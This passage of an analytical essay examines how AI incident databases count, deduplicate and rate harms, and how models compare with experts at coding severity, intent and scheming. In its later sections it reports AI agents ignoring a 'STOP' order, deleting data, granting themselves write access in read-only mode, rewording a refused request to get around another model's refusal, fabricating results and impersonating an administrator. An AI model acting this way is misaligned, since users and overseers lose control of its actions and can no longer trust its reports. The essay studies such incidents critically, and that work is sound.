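Many of the duplicates arise because the monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days. According to the methodology page, later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Four days is long enough for a car crash, but a death that families blame on a chatbot may return to the news over several years, as the parents sue, the company replies, a judge rules and the parties settle. The merging step is supposed to catch such stories, but it compares summaries, and a summary of the settlement may not closely resemble a summary of the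 death.

Merging can also combine unrelated stories, as it did in an OECD entry of 1 December 2026. In one story, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network in the UK as part of a test. In the other, attackers with AI tools breached real government networks in Canada. The Canadian breach also has its own entry on the same day, so the record counts it twice. The justification for the combined entry covers only the test, which it classifies as "realized harm" even though the network was simulated.

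In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cleaned up the records on a much larger scale. They wanted to know whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused, so they needed a list with one entry per incident. They started with records from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, another repository that people curate by hand. A language model first removed OECD entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part. It then grouped records of the same incident, mostly by comparing similar records dated within 45 days of each other.

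This left 9,001 incidents, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. The monitor listed roughly 17,000 entries at the time. Most of its other entries were hazards, stories without actual harm, duplicates, or incidents already in one of the other two databases.

The model had instructions to keep records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This rule suits a study that examines incidents one by one, but it inflates a published total. Even 45 days may be too short. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when a harm began and the date a database gave it, the database date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days later. The model also had to keep trend stories separate from the events they mention. This prevents real cases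 from being merged into a trend story, but a trend story that gets past the first check stays on the list as a separate incident.

*Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) takes a more cautious approach for the AI Incident Database. Its software finds existing incidents that resemble a new report and suggests them to the editors. The OECD's pipeline does a similar search but then lets a model decide.

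### Harms that never reach the news

Better filtering and merging can't add a harm that no journalist wrote about. Mengesha and colleagues describe six hurdles between a harm and a public record. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, write it down and pass it on to someone who reports it. The report then has to reach a database and fit its definition.

Modest differences at each hurdle compound. If one kind of harm has an 80% chance of clearing each of the six hurdles, about 26% of cases reach the record. If another kind has a 50% chance each time, fewer than 2% do. The first kind would look about 17 times as common even if both were equally frequent. Mengesha and colleagues expect a shocking chatbot answer that goes viral in the United States to be likely to reach the record. Their hypothetical example of a harm that is unlikely to reach it is a credit-scoring model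 that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

Companies disclose few of the incidents that journalists miss. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them. They also warn that reliance on the media makes large, English-speaking companies too prominent in the databases.

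Human curation is also limited by what people submit. By the spring of 2026, the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. In a review of the spring entries, the database's editors wrote that deepfake scams are prominent in its intake because they are prominent in the news, and stressed how much the record needs reporting in other languages (AI Incident Database, 2026). TIME likewise attributed part of the rise in the database's numbers to growing media attention.

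The OECD acknowledges the limitation in the title of its report *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). The report sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. The monitor's developers also compare incidents with the total volume of AI news. In a talk in January 2026, the OECD team reported that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI-related events stayed stable. This comparison corrects for general growth in AI news, but not for changes in editors' interest in harm relative to other topics, such as product launches.

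### Records built on other records

Each record also supplies data for others. MIT's tracker inherits whatever the AI Incident Database's editors included or left out. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes an incident index for insurers that combines entries from the same database with lawsuit counts and Anthropic's disclosures. A death that leads to a lawsuit could enter such an index twice, as an incident and as a lawsuit.

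The press belongs to this chain as well, because it both supplies the records and reports on them. On 29 August 2026 the OECD's monitor added an entry that began with another organisation's count, OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*. The count came from the Loss of Control Observatory, a project with British government funding that uses a language model to score posts on X in which users describe AI systems misbehaving. The Chinese technology site behind IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gave the exact figures, 306 cases in July against 158 in June. (That is a rise of 93.67%. The headline has two digits the wrong way round.)

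The observatory shared its findings with *The Guardian*, and other outlets then reported them. The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, ran the story twice within half an hour, first as *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) and then as *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The second version mentions that the cases come from users' posts on X.

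The OECD's summary describes "over 300 real-world incidents" and names the observatory, but omits that the evidence consists of social media posts and that a model helped to score them. The justification lists injury to people through cyberattacks and disruption of digital infrastructure among the harms, and describes them as direct and significant, but the harm types on the same entry are "public interest" and "psychological".

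The monitor therefore counts 306 alleged cases as one incident, and any case that made the news separately may already have its own entry. An assessor like the one Mengesha and colleagues built, which takes its numbers from titles and descriptions, could easily count the same entry as 300 harms.

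## Rating how severe a harm is

Several incident records rate the severity of each case, but severity is one of the labels that experts agree on least. MIT's AI Incident Tracker rates it on a published scale, and its team compared eight models with two human experts on that scale and four other taxonomies.

### The MIT scale

Mylius's original scale covers ten types of harm: injury to people, financial loss, damage to property, infrastructure or the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, privacy breaches, and harm to civil rights or democratic norms. An incident gets a separate score for each type, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT FutureTech, a research group at the university, published a full set of thresholds when it used the scale to survey experts about future risks. These are the thresholds for three of the types:

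| Score | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
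| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity | $100 billion and above | Global loss of privacy |

On this scale, the bromide poisoning is a 2 for physical harm, because the man spent three weeks in hospital and survived. Financial loss is a 1 or a 2, depending on whether the coder counts the hospital bills. Toxic content is a 1, since misinformation only reaches level 2 when it affects thousands of people. The other seven types are all 1. The psychosis gets no score, because psychological harm was added later.

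The highest score is therefore 2, or "minor", which seems too mild for three weeks in hospital with hallucinations. If the man had died, the score would have been 3, the same as for an accident that killed 99 people. The scale reserves its top two levels of physical harm for events with at least a hundred casualties, to leave room for catastrophes. Medical scales rate harm to individual patients. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) applies the World Health Organization's classes as none, mild, moderate, severe and death, so a single death gets the worst possible score. The same severity label can therefore mean very different things in records that use different scales.

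The thresholds also leave a gap between levels 4 and 5, where a financial loss of $50 billion would fall.

### The June 2026 pilot

The MIT AI Risk Initiative chose ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, one for each of the seven broad domains in its risk taxonomy and a second for each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and applied five taxonomies, following the same written instructions as the models. They weren't allowed to use outside information. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on labels, and the team scored the models against those labels.

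Four of the eight models were Anthropic's: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 (which the tracker was using at the time), Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The others were OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. With the original prompt, they compared with the experts' agreement with each other as follows:

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Ratings | Models compared with the human baseline |
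|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | A score from 1 to 5 for each of ten harm types | 100 | Several above it; Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 by the most |
| EU AI Act risk level | One of four regulatory tiers | 10 | Mostly well below it; four models worse than chance |
| Causal | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and at what stage | 30 | All eight comfortably above it |
| Domain | One of seven broad areas of risk | 10 | Most close to it; Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly above |
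| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower areas | 10 | Close to it, or about one incident short |

The two experts agreed on severity at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of only 0.31, compared with 0.56 on the EU risk level. The team suggests reasons for the disagreements, including differences in the reviewers' experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that call for judgement.

The four models that did worse than chance on the EU level were Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B. Gemma was also one of the three best at severity, so a model can be good at one of these judgements and bad at the other. The EU's AI Act bans systems with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk systems, imposes lighter transparency duties on limited-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk systems alone. These tiers depend mainly on a system's purpose, not the damage it did. A general chatbot whose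 advice contributed to a poisoning can belong in a lower tier than a hiring tool that has hurt nobody. The MIT team reports that models had difficulty telling the definitions apart, and confusing a system's tier with the severity of the harm may be part of the reason.

Errors on the EU level were fairly balanced, with 43% too high and 57% too low across all the models and prompts. The team added clarifications to the prompt that addressed this taxonomy. With the clarifications, Opus 4.6 reached the human baseline on all five taxonomies, but only on the incidents the team had used to write the clarifications.

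The team also ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 was the most self-consistent, at 94% on average across the five taxonomies, and Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was among the models that beat the severity baseline most clearly. It may be more consistent on severity than on the other taxonomies, but a model can evidently do well in a comparison with experts and still change many of its labels between runs.

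The causal taxonomy was the easiest for the models, but its score pools three questions: who was responsible, what anyone intended, and whether the harm arose before or after the system's release. The last question probably has the same answer for nearly every incident that reaches the news, so good agreement on it could hide weaker agreement on the other two.

### What it means to match experts who disagree

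The MIT AI Risk Initiative now describes the tracker as agreeing with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. For severity, that baseline agreement between experts is 0.31.

The experts may have agreed on most ratings despite this low figure. Most incidents involve only one or two types of harm, so most of the 100 severity ratings were probably 1s, and kappa is low when one label dominates. If each expert gave 85 ones and 15 twos, a QWK of 0.31 would mean they agreed on about 82 of the 100 ratings. But they would agree on only about six of the 24 harms that at least one of them scored above 1, which are the harms that users of the record care about.

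Doctors who code harm have the same problem. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, general practitioners reviewed 3,447 cases and agreed on 92.9% of them about whether avoidable harm had occurred, but their kappa was only 0.12. When the study team compared its own judgements with theirs on 335 cases, the kappa was 0.37. The practitioners often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody. This study is closer to incident coding than most medical studies of models, because the reviewers worked from written records of real events.

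A low baseline also makes it hard to recognise a good model. By the third-rater calculation, another expert of the same quality would score about 0.37 against the MIT consensus. Under the same assumptions, a coder that always gave the true score would have a QWK of 4r / (1 + 3r), where r is the agreement between the two experts. This is 0.90 when r = 0.70, but only 0.64 when r = 0.31, because the consensus would then contain so many errors.

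A score above 0.31 shows that the models weren't guessing, since a model that rated everything 1 would have scored zero, but it doesn't show that their severity ratings are accurate. Of the two ordered scales, the models did much worse on the one where the experts agreed more, which is a little worrying.

### Scores in a narrow band

The MIT team warns that models can show *score-range bias*, which it describes as ratings clustering in a narrow band of the scale. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, uses the term for a related problem, in which a model's ratings are highly sensitive to the range of scores it can choose from. Fujinuma found this in Llama and Qwen models rating summaries. Models from the same family had similar biases, so checking one against another may not reveal them.

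Clustering is clearest in a study of a medical test in which patients draw a clock. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026), models scored 597 drawings from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), with about 100 drawings at each level. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score 92% of the time, about as often as the best image-recognition system trained specifically for the task. But of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5, it gave only 22 a 5 and 60 a 4. Of the 97 that humans scored 0, it gave 57 a 1. The other models showed the same pattern more strongly.

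Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on the best drawings, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. Removing the medical vocabulary, in case it was making the model cautious, made the results worse overall. People also avoid extreme scores, and Zhang and colleagues speculate that models learn the habit from training on human preferences.

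If incident coders behave this way, they will underrate the gravest harms, and a statistic that counts near misses as agreement will barely reflect the error. The evidence is indirect, since scoring a picture is quite different from reading a news story. Many low scores can also be correct. An earlier view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker had only one incident with a score above 1 for environmental damage, and few reported AI incidents directly damage the environment. To tell whether low scores are biased or accurate, researchers would need a test set with similar numbers of incidents at every level, as Zhang and colleagues had. MIT's pilot chose its ten incidents by domain, so it can't show how models score the most severe harms.

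Models can also differ from people in opposite directions on the same scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models with human annotators on social media comments. The annotators had answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol used a Rasch model, which separates how hateful a comment is from how strict the rater is. It describes the odds that a rater picks one answer over the next milder one:

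log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − rater's threshold − threshold for that answer

All nine models had lower thresholds than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily overall. But on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, they generally flagged comments less readily than their overall thresholds would predict. Sachdeva and Boudol's reading of individual cases suggests that the models take the most serious questions more literally while applying the general "hate speech" label more broadly.

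The models' answers to the most serious questions also didn't form a proper scale, because a stronger answer didn't reliably require a more hateful comment. Yet the models agreed well with each other on violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.76). Reversing the order of the questions made the less capable models significantly less likely to flag comments, which could matter for a tool that scores ten or more harm types in one request.

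### When the report leaves out the facts

Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's in around 20% of incidents. This is a large error when most ratings are probably between 1 and 3. Such errors were more common in qualitative categories than in numerical ones, which fits CSET's view that data on tangible harm are more consistent. Some ratings were much further off, which Mylius traced partly to sparse or inconsistent reports.

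The version of the tool that Mylius describes rated severity in a separate step. The model first summarised the incident and listed the harms. A second request then rated each harm from that structured information alone, because commentary in the articles had led to misclassifications. This should keep an emotive headline from raising the score, but the second step can't use a relevant fact that the first one missed.

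The rule for missing facts can change severity ratings a lot, whether a person or a model does the coding. CSET let its annotators answer "unclear". In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, which holds one version of CSET's coding, 46 incidents are rated negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate, 6 severe and 16 unclear. MIT's tracker rates an incident negligible if the reports mention no harm of the type being rated. If CSET had treated its unclear cases that way, the negligible group would have grown from 46 to 62. Under Li and colleagues' worst-case rule, the severe group would have grown from 6 to 22 if the worst case was always severe harm. Neither extreme is realistic for all 16 cases, but the rule could matter more than the choice of model.

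The chatbot that persuaded a user to have a dog put down shows the difference. Li and colleagues coded the case as significant harm to the user. A coder who used MIT's original ten types and kept to the reported facts would probably have scored it 1 throughout, because the only harm on the scale would be the loss of an animal worth less than $10,000. The worst-case rule suits Li and colleagues' purpose, which was to study what kinds of harm AI can cause, but it would be misleading in a count of severe harms. An "unclear" label is better for such a count, as long as published charts show how many cases it covers.

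Models don't all know when to use such a label. Han, Young and colleagues (2026), in *PSEBench*, tested 15 models on 5,074 synthetic hospital reports, which they based on Minnesota's rules about which medical events hospitals must report. In 257 of them, the facts were complete but the rules were ambiguous, so the right answer was "uncertain". Han and colleagues scored the models on these cases with F1, which combines how many of the ambiguous cases a model catches with how many of its "uncertain" answers are right:

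| Model | Correct verdicts, all cases (%) | F1 for ambiguous cases (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 12.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.3 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.3 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 79.7 |

GPT-5 could fail most of the ambiguous cases and still have high overall accuracy, because those cases were only 5% of the total. The newer GPT-5.5 did far better. In other cases, Han and colleagues withheld a decisive fact but let the model ask for it before answering, which a model coding a newspaper story usually can't do because it has nobody to ask.

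### When the raters disagree about severity

Researchers also need a rule for combining several ratings. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which tests medical advice from AI systems, counted a recommendation as severely harmful only if the physicians unanimously rated it so, and otherwise lowered it a level. Suppose three physicians each recognise a severe harm 80% of the time, independently. Requiring unanimity would identify only 51% of severe cases, whereas accepting any single "severe" rating would identify 99% but produce more false alarms. Two records based on identical ratings could therefore include very different numbers of severe harms.

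Taking the lower of two models' grades doesn't always correct for overrated severity. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) had two models grade facts for a benchmark of clinical notes as critical, supporting or peripheral, and used the lower grade when they disagreed. A clinician then graded 20 of the facts without seeing the models' grades and matched them on 14. Of the seven facts the models had graded as critical, the clinician graded four lower. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the top category deserves a separate check.

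### Harm that happened and harm that might have

CSET's framework also separates harm that occurred from harm that may occur. Medicine has different scales for the two, according to *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026). Some scales grade the outcome clinicians observed, and others grade the potential harm of an error whose outcome is unknown.

The AI Incident Database includes near misses, so a severity rating can depend on whether the coder scores actual or potential harm. If nobody was hurt when self-driving Uber cars ran red lights, the incident scores 1 for actual physical harm. It scores 3 if the coder imagines a pedestrian on the crossing. Both ratings are reasonable, so the codebook has to specify which kind of harm to score.

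Potential harm seems especially hard for models to rate. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined the individual decisions that AI systems made while working through medical cases. A model judge agreed with clinicians' reference labels at a kappa of 0.54 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but at only 0.21 on whether a decision was potentially unsafe. It rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. The clinicians gave lower harm ratings to 71% of the decisions that the judge placed at the highest level of harm. They also agreed with each other least on harm, so the judge's errors don't account for all of the disagreement. Still, a model with this tendency could make a record of near misses look about twice as alarming as it would if experts had rated it.

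### One death and many small losses

Mylius doesn't claim that a 3 for one type of harm is equivalent to a 3 for another. Treating them as equivalent would be odd, because one death, a $1 million fraud and a data breach affecting 2,000 people would then rank equally, and election interference would rank below them at 2.

Ranking all incidents by severity requires comparing different types of harm. MIT FutureTech told the experts in its survey to use the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) follows the same rule for unsafe medical advice. Its severity scores are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and adding scores makes little sense. Its judge scores advice using written examples, in which "Stop your insulin" is a 5 and trying a saline rinse is a 1. But taking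 the highest score gives an incident with one serious harm the same score as an incident with five, so the study also reports the number of harm categories.

Severity scores also depend on how editors divide up events. Suppose an AI-assisted scam takes $5,000 from each of 1,000 people. If editors record it as one incident, the loss is $5 million and scores 3, but if they record each victim separately, every incident scores 1 and the record contains no substantial harm. Conversely, a composite narrative can combine many small harms into a single entry with a high score. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges that its scale misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

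### Do models rate harm higher than experts do?

Language models do not consistently rate severity as human experts do. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) compared a model judge with licensed clinicians on conversations between patients and health chatbots. The judge's clinical safety scores were 0.95 points lower on average, meaning that it rated the conversations as more dangerous. The paper describes this as a desirable direction for an evaluation standard. That's reasonable for a test that a chatbot must pass before release, but in a public record the same caution would exaggerate the harm. In cybersecurity, models rated risks as less severe than experts did. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five models' risk ratings were 1.66 points lower than those of human experts on average. No single correction to a model's severity scores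 would therefore work in every field.

One expert can also tend to give higher scores than another. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), two experts scored chatbot responses to mental health crises on a five-point scale. One gave the higher score in 33.2% of cases and the lower in only 6.8%. A model compared with just one of them could look harsh or lenient depending on which expert it was.

Some validation studies don't test severity ratings, even when the model produces them. *MHSafeEval* (2026) had a model rate harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5, but two experts judged only whether each dialogue was harmful. The researchers counted every score of 2 or more as harmful. The model caught between 91.5% and 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful, but this doesn't show whether it can distinguish a 2 from a 5.

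For a more thorough comparison, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at various levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human help. The possible ratings were best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, high potential for harm, and not relevant. Four models rated the conversations using the same detailed form.

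The clinicians agreed with each other at a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.77. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o as an extra rater, alpha was 0.76, so the model agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. It also had no strong tendency to rate harm too high or too low. In 1,350 comparisons with individual clinicians, it underestimated high-potential harm 61 times and overestimated it 53 times. But the four models missed 15% to 23% of the cases that matter most. The clinicians' consensus identified high potential for harm in 106 ratings, and the models caught only 82 to 90 of them.

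Agreement was much higher than the 0.31 in MIT's pilot, which is encouraging for severity coding with a good codebook. But Bentley and colleagues gave every rater the whole conversation and asked about the chatbot's behaviour, not about what happened to a person afterwards. In the bromide case, a clinician could rate ChatGPT's answer as unsafe without knowing any more about the patient, but to rate the harm they would also need to know that he ate the bromide salt for three months and what happened to him in hospital.

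## Judging intent and assigning responsibility

A severity score describes what happened to someone. Codebooks also ask how it came about, and they often merge three questions that can have different answers. Did a person intend the harm? Did the AI system act against its instructions or conceal something? And who is responsible for the result? These four cases all have different combinations of answers:

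| Case | Did a person intend harm? | Did the system disobey or conceal? | Who might be responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide poisoning | No | No sign of it, but the chat log is missing | The man, OpenAI |
| Deepfake investment scam | Yes | No, the tool did what the scammer wanted | The scammer, perhaps the tool's developer |
| An email agent deletes hundreds of messages after its user types "STOP" | No | It disobeyed | The user who gave it access, the agent's developer |
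| An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency treasury receives a manipulative request for a small sum and sends about $270,000 | Probably | It went far beyond the request | The person who asked, the treasury's owner, the agent's developer |

The poisoning and the deleted emails would both be "unintentional" in most records, although the first involved a chatbot answering a question and the second an agent ignoring an order to stop. Scores can also merge separate questions, as the pooled causal score in MIT's pilot did.

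### What a person meant

Intent is obvious in a deepfake scam, but it's much harder to judge when someone asks a chatbot for something dangerous and says it's for a novel. People who build content filters have to deal with such requests all the time. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 of them in the AIMS dataset. They chose difficult prompts, to which a classifier they had trained for the purpose assigned a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Annotators read each prompt without further context, wrote one sentence about what the user was trying to achieve, and rated the prompt on a four-point scale from completely safe to completely harmful.

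When Ferrao and colleagues reduced the ratings to "safe" or "harmful", annotators who rated the same prompt agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.55. The kappa does not cover intent, so the team compared descriptions of intent using cosine similarity, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers and measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.62 between pairs of human descriptions and 0.50 between human descriptions and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

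The 0.62 is hard to interpret because descriptions of harmless and harmful intent can share most of their words, as in "wants to learn how to pick a lock for a story" and "wants to learn how to pick a lock for a burglary". In a smaller but more informative test, a domain expert and a second person judged whether each of 100 model-written intent descriptions was faithful enough to keep, given the prompt and a human description. They agreed on 80% of them (kappa 0.60). Gemma-3-27B, which did this job in the team's training pipeline, agreed with the expert on 74% (kappa 0.48).

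Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary prompts, since the team picked the hard ones. A coder with a full news report also knows what the user did next, which the annotators didn't. But news reports rarely print the whole conversation, and a coder may have only the user's later account of what they meant.

AIMS also suggests a way to improve coding. Ferrao and colleagues trained several safety classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a label. The classifier they rewarded for stating intent faithfully had the best average score across five outside benchmarks. An incident codebook could similarly have the model coder write down the person's apparent goal before choosing "intentional" or "unintentional". A reviewer could then see whether a wrong label came from misreading the person's intent or misapplying the rule.

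### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The most ambitious attempt to code the conduct of AI systems is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe its prototype in the study that compared nine models on 52 posts. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals the user or developer doesn't share. Their broader category of "scheming-related" behaviour requires only misalignment or concealment, so an agent that disobeys openly can count.

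The prototype covered posts on X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, in four stages:

1. **Collection.** The software searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting misbehaviour or alarm (the list runs from "sandbagging" to "yikes"), and included either an image or a link to a shared chat. It found 3,391,950.
2. **Screening.** A cheap model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. This left 183,420.
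3. **Scoring.** Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and gave it a score from 0 to 9. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. **Deduplication.** The team grouped posts about the same incident, which left 698 incidents.

The score rates the strength and credibility of the evidence. A 3 means the behaviour could easily be an ordinary error or a misunderstanding by the user. A 5 means the post contains clear evidence and a scheming-related explanation is more plausible than mundane ones, though the evidence may be partial or the behaviour minor. A 7 means the evidence should concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 means it is unambiguous.

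Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. The total therefore depends heavily on the threshold. A coder who scored every incident one point lower would have found 182 incidents.

The single score also combines several judgements, because higher scores require both better evidence and more serious or more strategic behaviour. If one coder gives a post 4 and another gives it 6, they may disagree about whether the screenshot is genuine or about what the agent did. The model also filled in separate fields for misalignment, concealment and harm, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues tested only the overall score against experts.

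Removing duplicates was difficult. One story, about the email agent that ignored "STOP", accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. The software first grouped posts with similar summaries, then merged groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. The second step wrongly merged six unrelated cases in which Claude had deleted different users' data, and a review of the larger groups separated them.

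The same review split five posts about Replit, a coding tool, into five incidents, apparently by mistake. According to the paper's descriptions, one was a round-up of misbehaviour by several products, one was a later report of a database deletion already on the list, and one was a follow-up to another listed case. *Fortune* also seems to have covered the original database deletion in July 2025, before the study period began. A few such errors make little difference to a total of 698. But the paper calls this step "manual review" and lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software for it, so it may have involved less human reading than the name suggests.

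### What the test on 52 posts measured

On the 52 test posts, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the experts' consensus (0.77) about as well as a third expert probably would have. The other eight models varied widely: three also reached "substantial" agreement, four were "moderate" and one was only "fair". All the models were fairly stable when they scored the same post three times (0.81 to 0.98), and Opus 4.6 was the most stable.

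Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tried averaging the scores of two models. No pair did better than Opus 4.6 alone, though the best pair, Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, came close. Averaging helps little or not at all if one coder is clearly weaker or if both misread the same posts.

The experts and the models worked from the same posts and the same rubric, so the test shows that Claude interprets a post much as an expert would. It can't show that either is right about what the AI system did, because nobody checked the 52 cases against server logs or interviewed the users. A convincing fake post would fool both the experts and the models, which would increase their agreement.

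### Error or intent

An agent that deletes a database its user wanted to keep may have pursued a different goal or misunderstood the request. Under the scoring prompt, the model should "default to mundane error" when in doubt, and choose the lower score when uncertain between two. This rule is sensible for recording something as alarming as scheming, since a false accusation spreads faster than a missed case. It is the reverse of the worst-case rule that Li and colleagues used for harm.

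However, Shaffer Shane and colleagues' own examples suggest that the model didn't always follow the rule. In one incident, a user told Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. The researchers write that the tool "misinterpreted" the instruction, which is a mundane error. In another, Claude Code ran a command that destroyed a company's production infrastructure, along with two and a half years of student submissions. The researchers write that capability limitations may explain such database deletions better than scheming does. But under the rubric, a post could score 5 only if the mundane explanation was the less plausible one, so these cases should have scored 4 or lower.

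The cases still matter, since the data was gone either way, but the 698 incidents are better described as cases where an AI system appeared to act against someone's wishes than as cases of scheming. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the more severe harms are difficult to verify as strategic scheming, and that it is hard to establish scheming conclusively in any individual incident. The News International dropped this distinction when it introduced the observatory's later figures as reports of AI systems "escaping users' control, lying and ignoring instructions".

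The rule will also give different results as models improve. Incompetence is a good explanation when an old model ignores an instruction, but it is less convincing when the model routinely finishes a day's work without help, so the same behaviour might score a point higher. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this shift. Inferring more from a capable model's behaviour is reasonable in a single case, but it makes scores from different years hard to compare.

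### What a screenshot can show

A screenshot can show that a system's action conflicted with an instruction. In one of the published examples, OpenAI's Codex was running in read-only mode. It acknowledged this in its visible reasoning, then gave itself permission to write and saved a file. In another, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Claude Code, which then rewrote its request to say that the transcript was for people with hearing impairments. If the screenshots are real, they show both the restriction and how the system tried to get around it, so neither example requires a theory of what the system wanted.

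Screenshots are easy to edit. Links to shared chats are much harder to fake, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues, but agents that work in a command line don't usually produce them. Even a genuine screenshot leaves out whatever came before it, which might include the user telling the system to play a villain. The scoring model is instructed to give a post 0 if the user engineered the behaviour, so it has to judge the user's intent before the system's conduct, often without seeing the user's instructions.

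The one incident that scored 8 shows how much more evidence judging intent takes. An AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used open-source library, and Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and "prejudice". Shambaugh wrote a detailed account, and the agent's owner later released its standing instructions. They didn't explicitly tell the agent to be aggressive, although that would have been an obvious explanation for its behavior. Very few posts on X come with that sort of documentation.

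Many of the other examples rely on the system's statements about itself. Some quote its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In one, Gemini used a stored fact about a user, and its chain of thought included a plan to hide where the fact came from. Shaffer Shane and colleagues warn that such text doesn't always reflect the process that produced the answer, and they advise extra caution with incidents that depend on it.

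A system's confession is even weaker evidence of intent. A coding agent that had invented results said it did this "so you'd stop being angry", and another system said it had made up performance figures "to sound authoritative". A chatbot can produce a plausible motive for almost anything when an angry user demands one, and it may have no access to whatever caused the earlier output. A coder should treat the invented results as evidence and the confession as more output from the same unreliable source.

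The wording of the summaries makes intent harder to judge. Verbs such as "admitted", "pretended" and "falsely claimed" attribute intent to a system before the reader reaches the evidence. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, makes a similar complaint about press coverage and calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. But the same article quotes an account of OpenAI agents that took over an old wiki and created a user name identical to the administrator's except for one letter, which was swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike. That is hard to describe without a word like "impersonate". Coders could record the observable part (the agent made an account whose name imitated the administrator's) and leave the motive blank. The quoted account does roughly this by describing the reasons as unknown.

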